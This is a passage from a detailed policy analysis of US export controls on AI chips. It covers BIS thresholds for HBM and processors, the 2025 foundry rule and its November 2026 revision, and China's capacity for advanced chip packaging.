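Until December 2024, Chinese chip designers could import HBM without a US licence and package it with their own processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a paragraph for HBM, 3A090.c, which covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Bandwidth density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area or, if the stack is in a package, the package's bandwidth divided by the package's area.

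A stack of HBM3E, the kind in the B200, has a rated bandwidth of about 1,200 GB/s and measures roughly 11 by 11 millimetres:

Bandwidth density = 1,200 ÷ 121 = 9.9 GB/s per square millimetre

That is about five times the threshold. A GDDR7 chip, the fast memory in gaming graphics cards, delivers about 128 GB/s from a package of 168 square millimetres, or about 0.8 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS could therefore restrict HBM without restricting ordinary memory, and it noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. It chose bandwidth density over bandwidth alone because designers could get around a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

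BIS made a licence exception for memory with a bandwidth below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. The original HBM2, from 2016, delivers 256 GB/s from about 92 square millimetres, which is about 2.8 GB/s per square millimetre and therefore under the limit. To use the exception, the exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country, sell directly to the company that designed the processor, and ship directly to the packaging plant. The finished chip must also generally stay below the limits in 3A090.a and .b.

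If the packaging plant does not belong to a company from the United States or a partner country, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who counts the memory stacks in them. The exporter must investigate any discrepancy of more than 1 per cent and report it to BIS if it remains unexplained. For denser memory, a licence application from a Chinese-owned company faces a presumption of denial, while a foreign company with a plant in China can expect approval.

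The memory control stops applying once the memory is packaged into a processor. BIS excludes packages that combine HBM and logic from 3A090.c if their main function is processing, and classifies the whole device by its TPP and performance density. An HBM stack on its own base die still counts as memory. BIS reasoned that the limits on processors were enough to control the finished device, but that holds only if nobody removes the memory. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that intermediaries had shipped Samsung's HBM2E to China packaged with a cheap logic die, using weak solder so that buyers could easily remove the memory. HBM2E's bandwidth density is too high for the licence exception, but the logic die's performance was low enough to keep the package outside 3A090.

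### Case-by-case licences since January 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review for chip exports to China and Macau. This review is open to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The limits affect how likely an exporter is to get a licence, but not which chips need one.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
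| Limit for case-by-case review | below 21,000 | below 6,500 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 7,700 GB/s |

BIS named the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 combines the H100's die with more and faster memory. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit.

BIS wrote the definitions with multi-die packages in mind. Exporters must add up the bandwidth to all the processor's working memory, whether it is HBM in the package or separate chips on the circuit board. They report the speed of the processor's external links separately, and BIS states that this figure excludes links to other chips in the same package. The 10 terabytes a second between the B200's two dies would appear in neither figure. This omission does little harm because the TPP already includes both dies.

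These limits don't take performance density into account. Half a B200, with one compute die and four memory stacks, would have a TPP of about 18,000 and bandwidth of 3,850 GB/s, well below both limits. Two of them could do as much computation as a full B200, though with a slower link between the dies. BIS guarded against this with two other conditions. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which excludes new models. Exports to China and Macau also can't exceed 50 per cent of what the company has shipped to American customers since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. The cap for a model made only for China would be zero.

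BIS states the cap in units in its introduction to the rule and in combined TPP in the legal text. The two give the same result if every unit has the same TPP. The applicant must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users, and that the buyer will keep out prohibited remote users.

Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, external link speed and the amount of memory in the package. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample that it chooses from each batch. TSMC packages Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so they must be shipped to the United States before they can go to China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for direct shipments from other countries.

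The finished package is the right thing to test, because a chip has its full TPP and memory bandwidth only once its dies and memory are connected. A laboratory can confirm a chip's performance on the day of the test, but it may have more trouble showing that a buyer can't restore cores or links the manufacturer disabled. BIS partly addresses this by requiring applicants to explain any change in a product's specifications since launch.

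### Changes since January

BIS has since concentrated on who can use the chips and where. Its guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement for Chinese companies' operations abroad still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) traces confusion about the requirement to May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing a rule it had moved the requirement into. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added in June that the guidance also covers computers and other products containing 3A090.a chips.

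Together with the January rule, this means that an application to send H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai gets case-by-case review, while one for the same company's data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. BIS may have wanted the chips where it can more easily see who owns them, but it did not give that reason.

The November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries and added Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's summary of the main provisions lists no change to the 3A090 thresholds or the January licence policy. BIS counts all the listed chips serving the customers concerned, including those in linked data centres, towards the rule's data-centre limit of 12 million TPP. For these chips, it makes no difference how the designer has divided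 the dies among packages. The four-die package from the earlier example would reach the limit at 2,500 units, but the same 10,000 dies in separate packages would not count because the rule does not cover unlisted chips.

### Is TPP enough without a memory limit?

TPP accounts best for the shift to packaging because each added compute die raises it. Performance density is a weaker measure because a designer with plenty of older non-planar silicon can lower it by adding that silicon to the package, and it most restricts small dies from the newest nodes. TPP's main fault is that it measures only arithmetic, so a designer can use more or faster HBM with the same compute dies without raising it.

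The H20 is the best evidence for adding a limit on memory bandwidth. It has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but reads its memory faster, at 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350. Running the 70-gigabyte language model discussed earlier, the H20 could produce 57 tokens a second for a single user and the H100 48. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. A threshold in 3A090 would bind everyone, whereas the letter binds only Nvidia.

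Packaging could take the H20's approach further. For example, a chip could combine two 800-square-millimetre dies, with a total TPP of only 2,500, and the B200's eight memory stacks. Its performance density would be 2,500 ÷ 1,600, or 1.56, just low enough to keep it outside 3A090. It would read memory at 7,700 GB/s and could produce 110 tokens a second for each of about 20 users. A single die with a TPP of 2,400 or more could not stay outside 3A090 this way, because it would need over 1,500 square millimetres to bring its performance density below 1.6, far more than the print limit allows.

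There are several objections to a memory threshold:

- **Splitting.** Memory bandwidth adds up across chips, so a buyer could divide a model between two processors that are each just under the limit. BIS would need a density test or a volume cap as well.
- **Memory on the die.** Some processors, such as those of the American company Groq, keep the model in fast memory on the logic die. A limit on external memory would miss them, although Groq's first chip has a TPP of about 6,000 and exceeds the existing limit anyway.
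- **Ageing.** The H200 needs six memory stacks to reach 4,800 GB/s, but three of the HBM4 stacks in Nvidia's Rubin would exceed 6,500. BIS would have to revise the number often or accept that it restricts more chips each year.
- **Lost sales.** Nvidia has argued that stopping sales of weaker chips hands the Chinese market to Huawei.

The technical objections are reasons to design the limit carefully, and most of them apply to TPP too. A memory bandwidth threshold of about 3,000 GB/s would catch the H20 but not gaming cards, the fastest of which reach about 1,800 GB/s. The January rule already contains the definition BIS would need. The argument about lost sales is harder to dismiss, but it depends on how much memory Huawei can get. As long as HBM is Huawei's tightest constraint, the company can't easily replace the chips that the threshold would keep out of China.

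## Why did packaging companies become gatekeepers, and what changed in November 2026?

The limits in 3A090 apply to the finished chip, which a foundry may never see. A designer can order wafers from TSMC, have them shipped to a packaging company it hired separately, and lie to TSMC about the final product. In its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS (2025) described how a customer could order a die with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors, the number at which BIS had told foundries to become suspicious, and then pay a packaging company to build it into a package that exceeds the limits.

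Even foundries that did the packaging themselves had trouble telling whether a chip exceeded the limits. A contract may forbid a foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from the file even when analysis is allowed. BIS had also found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, the count it used as a warning sign, could exceed the limits, so foundries that relied on that count would miss some of them.

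### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

BIS wrote the rule a few months after a case of this kind came to light at the foundry TSMC. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, the single-die predecessor of the 910C, and found that TSMC had made the compute die. Since 2020, American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei.

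In early 2025, CSIS cited government sources to put the number of dies at more than 2 million, and SemiAnalysis later estimated 2.9 million. Both figures are consistent with the $500 million that Huawei is thought to have spent on the wafers. At about $10,000 each, that would buy 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, which makes 4 million dies in total. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about half of them, or 2 million, would have no defects. Huawei could reach 2.9 million by also using dies with a few faulty cores switched off. The best estimate is therefore between 2 and 3 million dies, enough for 1 million to 1.5 million 910C chips, which use two dies each.

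The Huawei die would probably not have triggered BIS's warning sign. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on the same process generation, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At that density, the Huawei die would have about 44 billion.

Each of the two dies in the 910C was already above the control threshold before it was packaged. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, so each die has about 6,250, and the threshold is 4,800. TSMC went wrong because it did not know who the die was for or what it could do. The case therefore supports checks on the customer at least as much as checks on the package.

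In November 2024 the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping certain AI chips of 7 nm and finer to Chinese customers. The foundry rule followed in January, when BIS also added 14 companies in China and two in Singapore to the Entity List, its register of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Sophgo was among them.

### How the foundry rule works

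Before 2025, a foundry could generally accept a customer's description of a chip unless something looked suspicious. BIS reversed this for every logic chip made on a 16 or 14 nm process or a finer one, and for any logic chip with non-planar transistors. It presumes that such a chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs, which had to comply from 31 January 2025. They can overcome it in three ways:

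- If BIS has approved or authorised the chip's designer, the designer can state the TPP and performance density on a data sheet or in another document.
- If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, it can attest that the finished package has fewer transistors than a set limit.
- If an OSAT on BIS's approved list packages the chip, the OSAT can make the same attestation.

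A company that can't use any of these routes has to treat the chip as a controlled AI processor and meet any licence requirement that applies. In the second and third routes, the limit depends on the export date and on whether the package contains HBM.

| Date of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion transistors | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
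| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS gave no separate figure for 2028, though it presumably meant the 35 billion limit to continue. One paragraph of the legal text also mistakenly uses "below" where the introduction correctly has "exceeding", so that foundries are to presume a chip is controlled if its package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, rather than more.

The higher limits allow for ordinary chips, which gain transistors with each generation. BIS did not extend these limits to packages with HBM because few products other than AI processors need such expensive memory. But it did not ban HBM below 30 billion transistors, so a small processor with HBM can still pass.

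### The two lists and the quarterly reports

BIS began with 33 approved designers. They include Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Qualcomm and MediaTek, but also Boeing, Nokia and the payments company Block. The reviewing agencies looked at each company's ownership, compliance with export rules and history of buying advanced chips.

The second list has 24 packaging and testing companies, including ASE, Amkor, TSMC, Samsung and Intel. BIS also approved KESM of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil. Companies from China can't apply for either list, because BIS expects they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. Applicants for either list must keep records and agree to on-site reviews by American officials, and BIS can suspend companies or remove them from the lists.

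An authorised designer has a lighter, temporary status. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls, and it can't have a Chinese parent company. It doesn't need a decision from BIS in advance, but every three months it must let the foundry tell BIS who it is, which controlled or presumed-controlled chips it bought and how many of each.

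The foundry also fills in a vetting form with questions such as whether the order looks too large for the company, whether the company is paying more than the market price, and whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination. If the foundry can't explain a "yes", it has to investigate before it goes ahead. BIS gave this work to foundries because very few companies can make such chips, while many design them.

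### Counting transistors from the outside

A packaging company usually can't tell what a die does, but it can measure the die's area and count how many dies go into each package. BIS built the test on those two facts. For each die, the approximated transistor count is

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

where the density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. The "aggregated approximated transistor count" is the sum of these figures for every logic die in the final package that is made at 16/14 nm or finer or with non-planar transistors. Memory dies and older planar dies don't count. In practice, the foundry tells the OSAT which process it used, and the OSAT does the multiplication and reports back.

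BIS did not publish a list of densities. Common estimates for TSMC are about 30 million transistors per square millimetre at 16 nm, 91 million at 7 nm and 138 million at 5 nm. With the figure of 224 million for the N3P process, a package reaches the limits at these areas:

| Process | 30 billion | 35 billion | 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 1,000 mm² | 1,167 mm² | 1,333 mm² |
| 7 nm | 330 mm² | 385 mm² | 440 mm² |
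| 5 nm | 217 mm² | 254 mm² | 290 mm² |
| 3 nm (N3P) | 134 mm² | 156 mm² | 179 mm² |

At 16 nm, 30 billion transistors would need 1,000 square millimetres, which is too large to print as a single die. At 7 nm, they fit on a die 40 per cent as large as the A100's. Phone processors are generally below the print limit. For example, Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 3 nm phone chip from 2025, covers about 109 square millimetres.

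BIS counts the transistors in the whole package, so a designer can't get round the limit by ordering small dies and joining them later. A 7 nm die of 200 square millimetres has about 18 billion transistors, so a package with two of them has about 36 billion. Loose dies also become harder to ship to a Chinese packaging plant as unlisted goods, because no Chinese plant is on the approved list and nobody there can attest to what the dies will become.

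Counting transistors also makes it harder to avoid the controls by adding cheap silicon to lower performance density. In the earlier example, adding 600 square millimetres of 12 nm silicon took a small, fast chip outside 3A090. If the chip's original 120 square millimetres are 5 nm silicon, the addition raises its transistor count from about 17 billion to about 35 billion. The designer would then need BIS's approval or authorisation to vouch for the chip.

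Multiplying density by area overstates the transistor count, because designers never fill a die as tightly as the process allows. The formula gives the A100 about 75 billion transistors, nearly 40 per cent more than it has. In close cases, BIS lets the company use standard design software to estimate the count from the layout file, but that file is confidential, and the formula was meant to make it unnecessary.

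A more serious weakness is that transistor count is a poor guide to performance. BIS thought it "very unlikely" that a package under the limit would be an advanced AI chip. But 217 square millimetres of the H100's silicon, just enough to hold 30 billion transistors at the 5 nm density figure, would have a TPP of about 4,200 and a performance density of 19.4, well within the range controlled by 3A090.a. The same calculation for Nvidia's Rubin gives 134 square millimetres and a TPP of 11,700. A slightly smaller chip of either design would fall below the transistor limit. The attestation removes only the presumption, so the chip would still legally need a licence if its destination required one, but the foundry would have no automatic reason to look further. Designers now get far more low-precision arithmetic from each transistor than they did in 2022, so even a fixed limit lets through more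 performance every year.

### Objections and a later deadline

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, filed comments on 14 March 2025, the last day BIS accepted them. The rule's design gives companies some obvious grounds for complaint.

One problem with the rule is its breadth. The 16 nm generation is more than ten years old, and manufacturers use it for televisions, network equipment and cars. A 16 nm television chip of 100 square millimetres has about 3 billion transistors, a tenth of the limit, yet the foundry has to obtain an attestation for it. Another problem is that the OSAT vouches to a government for a transistor count that depends partly on what the foundry tells it. The rule also causes problems for smaller designers. A company in Singapore, for example, could not become an authorised designer because Singapore is in neither of the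 eligible country groups, so it had to win full approval or rely on its packager.

BIS expected the burden to be small, estimating that the rule would add 375 licence applications a year. That estimate makes sense only if nearly all ordinary chips pass by one of the three routes, which seems reasonable for a television chip. The attestation is a nuisance, but the arithmetic takes minutes and the result is far below the limit.

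Approving designers took longer than planned. Designers in partner countries were supposed to apply by 13 April 2026 or lose their authorised status. A week before that date, BIS (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. Applicants can then remain authorised for another 180 days, until about the end of June 2027. A designer in Germany or Japan could therefore get advanced chips made for almost two years on the basis of the foundry's quarterly reports, without the government having vetted the designer.

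The rule was also still in effect in mid-2026, after a change of administration, according to the Washington law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), although BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips from the same week of January 2025. Without worldwide licensing, the presumption mattered mainly for chips going to China and other places where exports already needed a licence.

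### What BIS changed in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security used the rule of 19 November 2026 to "reduce the number of pathways" open to designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. It wanted more oversight of companies based in those countries that have their chips made elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and whether it applies depends on where the designer is or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

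For those designers, an attestation from the foundry or an approved OSAT is no longer enough. The countries include China and, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add more. If the conditions for approval and authorisation stay as they were in 2025, the position is now roughly this:

| Designer | Can its own performance figures clear a chip? | Can the packager's transistor count clear it? |
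|---|---|---|
| On the approved list, such as Nvidia or MediaTek | Yes | Not needed |
| In Taiwan or a partner country, not approved | Yes, while it remains authorised | Yes |
| In Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Only if BIS approves it | No longer |
| In China, or with a Chinese parent | No | No longer |

A Chinese designer now needs a licence for any chip at 16 nm or finer, however slow it is. A Singaporean designer can still apply for approval. Designers in partner countries can still rely on the packager's statement, which may matter more to them after June 2027, when any that BIS has not approved will lose their authorised status.

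The old routes had left a gap, because a package could be under the transistor limit and still perform well enough to be covered by 3A090.a. Suppose Sophgo had ordered a die of 320 square millimetres instead of 665. The formula gives such a die about 29 billion transistors at 7 nm, so an approved OSAT could have truthfully attested that a package containing one was under the limit. If the die performed as well for its size as Huawei's did, it would have a TPP of about 3,000 and a performance density of 9.4, enough for 3A090.a. Huawei could have put twice as many of these packages in its servers, though the links between them would have been slower.

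A designer could also conceal itself by ordering through a company in a third country. In South Korea, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) called the old route the "approved OSAT fast track". Foundries used it to process orders quickly from designers in third countries, and Washington cut it back to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies there. A shell company in Malaysia only had to place the order and choose a packager from the approved list. Nobody needed to lie about the transistor count, and the packager had no duty, beyond its ordinary customer checks, to find out who would end up owning the chips.

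The same article reports fears that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies will lose business. Six of the 24 companies on the approved OSAT list are Korean. Their approval was valuable because they could offer foreign designers a way to comply with the rule without a licence, but it is now worth less.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have chosen this solution. It said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and agencies rarely attribute their own rules to someone else. The officials who know the technical details may have had less influence than usual, which would help explain why the change covers so many ordinary chips, but there is no direct evidence of that.

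### The first orders to stop

The rule took effect three days after its public filing, with a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already in transit. TSMC responded immediately. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the company will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nm and finer unless customers get American licences. Chinese designers can mostly still use its 28 and 40 nm processes, but without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC confirmed only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied.

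The condition on 28 and 40 nm chips goes further than the presumption in the 2025 rule, which does not cover planar processes. TSMC may just be cautious, since a package of many 28 nm dies could in theory reach a TPP of 4,800 and fall under 3A090.a, and a customer that asks for HBM beside a 28 nm die is probably trying to build an AI processor. With this condition, TSMC treats advanced packaging itself as a warning sign, which BIS has not done.

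Samsung has paused some shipments too. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that both foundries told customers certain deliveries would stop while they applied for licences. It also cites Nikkei Asia's finding that TSMC had paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied. Some of these pauses may therefore end within weeks, once TSMC has established who owns the customer.

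Many of the affected products have nothing to do with AI. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. Before November, a foundry could clear a phone chip by showing that it was small enough. Now it has to presume that a Chinese company's phone chip is a data-centre processor, and no attestation can overturn that presumption.

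Chinese phone makers can still buy processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek, because both are approved designers and can certify their own phone chips. The American rule on AI processors hurts Chinese designers such as Xiaomi, which spent years developing a chip to replace those suppliers. It may therefore send phone business back to an American company and a Taiwanese one, and Chinese officials can fairly point out that this has little to do with national security.

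BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule stays in force meanwhile. BIS could compromise by bringing back the packager's attestation for these designers with a much lower transistor limit. If the limit were 5 billion transistors, a 16 nm die could be up to 167 square millimetres, enough for most television chips and many car chips. A 7 nm die would reach the limit at 55 square millimetres, and with the same performance per square millimetre as the Huawei die, it would have a TPP of only about 500. Modern phone processors would still need licences.

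### The packager's word or the designer's name

In 2025 BIS based its controls on what was in the package, but for designers in the listed countries it now bases them on who ordered it. A die's area is easy to check, and anyone who opens the package could catch a packager that lies about it. Ownership is much harder to verify. A Chinese company that can no longer use a Malaysian shell can try a Taiwanese or German one, which could claim authorised status if it conceals its parent and gets past the foundry's vetting form. Listing more countries makes this harder and more expensive, but Sophgo had already shown that a customer can deceive the world's most experienced foundry for some time.

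On the other hand, the packager can't give BIS the information it most needs, because even an honest transistor count doesn't show a chip's performance or its final user. The Sophgo order was illegal mainly because the dies were for Huawei, and a foundry can't learn that by measuring silicon. Applying the change to Chinese designers therefore makes sense as a way to close the gap, although the change is broader than it needs to be. The case for applying it to a genuine company in Singapore or Brazil is weaker, because BIS could have kept the packager's count and added the quarterly reports it already requires for authorised designers.

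The law now relies more heavily on the process node. Under the 2025 rule, 16 nm was only the threshold for further tests of a chip's transistors, memory and packaging. For a Chinese designer using TSMC or Samsung, the node now determines whether the chip needs a licence. The designer can't use packaging to avoid the rule, because it can't obtain the advanced dies to package. The node is still no better as a measure of performance, and BIS has made it effective by accepting that the rule will cover slow television chips as well as fast AI processors.

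The line also matters only at foundries subject to American rules. A Chinese designer that loses its place at TSMC can turn to SMIC, where it would compete with Huawei for wafers. Moving a chip like Xiaomi's to SMIC's best process, which has about half the density of TSMC's 3 nm, would roughly double its area to 210 square millimetres. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the rate that Epoch AI's example implies for SMIC, 10 million such chips would take about 60,000 wafers. That is a month of SMIC's forecast output at 7 nm and below, and more than 12 times what the Ascend 950 is expected to need in a month. Even a few such phone chips could leave fewer wafers for AI processors in the short run, though the orders would also help SMIC pay for more capacity.

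## How far can China package AI chips and make their memory by itself?

A Chinese designer that moves production of its dies from TSMC to SMIC also needs a company to package them and, for an AI processor, an HBM supplier. Packaging is easier to find in China than HBM. Four of the world's ten largest packaging and testing companies in 2024 were Chinese, judging by the Gartner ranking in The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026). For HBM, designers depend mostly on one Chinese company, CXMT, which is still learning to make it.

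### Who can package an AI processor?

JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian are China's largest OSATs, but a much smaller company, SJ Semiconductor, leads in interposer packaging. SMIC and JCET founded it in 2014 in Jiangyin, in eastern China. The United States put SJ on the Entity List in December 2020, and SMIC sold its stake the next year. According to The Star, the sale was widely seen as a way to protect SJ from American restrictions, although some already applied by then.

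SJ earned 85 per cent of mainland China's revenue from interposer packaging in 2024, according to *盛合晶微（688820.SH）新股覆盖研究*, a broker's note on the company's share sale (李, 2026). TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026) puts SJ's share of the world market at about 8 per cent.

The large OSATs moved into this work from ordinary packaging. 李 points out that some companies with that background mostly do only the last stage, mounting the finished assembly on its substrate. Making the interposer requires a wafer factory's deposition, etching and polishing steps, and SJ started with those methods.

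| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Chiplet and interposer packaging |
|---|---|---|
| JCET | 36.0 billion yuan | Expanding production with its own chiplet process, XDFOI |
| Tongfu | 23.9 billion yuan | Packages AMD's multi-die processors |
| Huatian | 14.5 billion yuan | Set up a subsidiary for this work in 2025 |
| SJ Semiconductor | 4.7 billion yuan | Silicon interposers in large-scale production |

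Smaller companies, including specialist packaging houses and chiplet start-ups, are also entering advanced packaging, according to *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026). The count of 20 shows how many companies are interested, but little about how much they can make. One newcomer, Xinde Semiconductor, opened in 2020 and offers interposer packaging, but its 2024 revenue was only 827 million yuan (about $120 million), and it lost more than 350 million yuan in both 2022 and 2023.

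SJ is unusually open about which of its methods are in production. Its half-year report, which it published under its Chinese name as 盛合晶微 (2026), gives the stage of each by the middle of 2026:

| Method | Closest TSMC equivalent | Stage at SJ |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon interposer, up to about 3 times the print limit | CoWoS-S | Large-scale production |
| Polymer interposer | CoWoS-R | Small trial production |
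| Silicon bridges | CoWoS-L | Validated |
| Stacked dies with very small solder bumps | – | Large-scale production |
| Hybrid bonding | SoIC | Validated |

SJ claims it is not a generation behind the world's leaders in silicon interposers. The claim is fair on size, because TSMC's own silicon interposers reach only slightly more than three times the print limit. But TSMC has moved its largest products to bridges and already makes packages of five times the limit in volume. SJ finished developing a bridge process for six times the limit only in the first half of 2026 and has not yet used it to make a customer's product in volume.

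A package three times the print limit, or about 2,570 square millimetres, is large enough for Huawei's present processors. It can hold the Ascend 950DT's two compute dies, its input-output dies and its memory. The nine-die package that would match a B200 would cover about 4,500 square millimetres, so Huawei could build it only with the new process. Huawei's plan to make up for weaker dies with bigger packages therefore depends on how well SJ or a rival can produce bridges in volume.

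### Customers, plans and output

SJ's multi-die packaging grew from 5 per cent of revenue in 2022 to 56 per cent by mid-2025. This growth fits Whitney and colleagues' argument that American controls sped up Chinese work on packaging, although demand for AI chips would have raised the share anyway.

TrendForce reports that a single unnamed customer provided 74 per cent of SJ's revenue in the first half of 2025. Even if the customers who provided the other 26 per cent had bought only multi-die packaging, the main customer would still have bought more than half of SJ's multi-die packaging. SJ probably has other AI customers too, because two Chinese AI chip designers, Hygon and MetaX, were among the strategic investors in its flotation in April 2026, directly or through an affiliate.

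Revenue from this business then grew only 2.6 per cent year on year in the first half of 2026, to 1.83 billion yuan. 盛合晶微 does not attribute the slowdown to a single cause, but it mentions a tight supply of the core materials for multi-die packaging, without naming the materials.

Companies are nevertheless building a great deal of new capacity:

| Project | Investment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| JCET, Jiangyin | – | Opened in June 2026 |
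| JCET, Shanghai | 7.8 billion yuan ($1.15 billion) | First phase due in the second half of 2028 |
| SJ, two projects from its flotation | 11.4 billion yuan | Three-year projects, for 20,000 wafers a month |
| SJ, Jiangyin | 9.8 billion yuan | Construction began in May 2026 |
| SJ, Shanghai | 10 billion yuan | Construction began in June 2026 |

JCET's Shanghai plant is the best known of these, but it will produce nothing for some time. The first phase covers the building and its equipment, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*, and customers will then have to qualify their products there. Besides AI chips, the plant's intended products include memory and car electronics, according to Li (2026) in *Chinese chip packaging giant JCET plans US$1.1b AI chip packaging plant*. The plant that JCET has already opened serves power modules as well as AI computing,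 according to Li (2026) in *JCET opens 3D packaging plant to target AI power modules, CPO demand*.

SJ plans capacity for 16,000 wafers a month of interposer and similar packaging, and 4,000 of denser stacked packaging. The total is less than a sixth of the CoWoS capacity that TSMC should have by the end of 2026, but it would be plenty for China's current output of AI chips. A wafer holds about 20 of SJ's largest interposers. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 include 750,000 Ascends with HBM, which would take about 3,100 wafers a month if each used an interposer that large.

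SJ doesn't publish its current capacity, but we can estimate it roughly from revenue. If SJ charges $10,000 a wafer, its multi-die packaging revenue corresponds to about 4,500 wafers a month. That would be enough for the Ascends with HBM, with some left for other designers. But if all 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects needed a full interposer, they would take more than 6,000 wafers a month. The $10,000 price is a guess, so this estimate can't rule out a packaging shortage.

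### What Tongfu received from AMD

Tongfu acquired some of its skill from AMD, an American company. In April 2016 AMD sold Tongfu's affiliates an 85 per cent stake in its two packaging plants, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, for about $371 million. China's state semiconductor fund provided roughly three-quarters of the capital. The American committee that screens foreign investments did not review the sale, because packaging then seemed a routine business.

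A technology licence came with the plants. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, found its terms in Tongfu's reply to the Chinese securities regulator:

- The licence is free, permanent and irrevocable, and it continues even if AMD sells its remaining 15 per cent.
- The plants may use the technology for AMD and for other customers.
- It applies only to the Suzhou and Penang plants, and they can't transfer it.

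Wilcox argues that American controls apply to the movement of goods, so they can't take back technology that AMD transferred to Tongfu nine years before BIS wrote its first rules for packaging companies. The worry is that Tongfu will use that technology for Huawei. The 2016 filing lists Huawei's HiSilicon as an important customer. But Wilcox found no later filing that shows Tongfu using the technology for anyone other than AMD, and Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether its Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend chips.

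A government can't make engineers forget what they know. SJ, for example, quadrupled its revenue between 2022 and 2025 while on the Entity List. But Wilcox overstates the point by placing Tongfu beyond the reach of current American rules. The licence gives Tongfu AMD's permission, but AMD can't waive export law, so BIS can still restrict the machines, spare parts, dies and memory that the plants buy. The Penang plant can't join the approved OSAT list because its parent is Chinese, though AMD, as an approved designer, can keep sending its chips there.

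The technology is also old. The licence covers what AMD used in its own plants at the time, mainly flip-chip assembly and testing. AMD had already sold a graphics processor with HBM on an interposer in 2015, but ASE assembled it, and TSMC packages AMD's AI processors today. Wilcox reasonably describes the licensed processes as foundations for advanced packaging, but SJ became China's leader in interposers without them.

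Tongfu has probably learned more from ten years of work with AMD since the sale than from the 2016 documents. AMD began selling processors made of several chiplets in 2017, and TrendForce credits the partnership for Tongfu's early lead in chiplets. The United States could stop Tongfu from learning more this way by cutting off its business with AMD, but AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint ventures in the first nine months of 2025, and Wilcox believes no other supplier could take on so much work. This is a good argument against a sudden ban but a weaker one against a gradual ban, because experienced OSATs can add capacity within two or three years.

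### CXMT's progress with HBM

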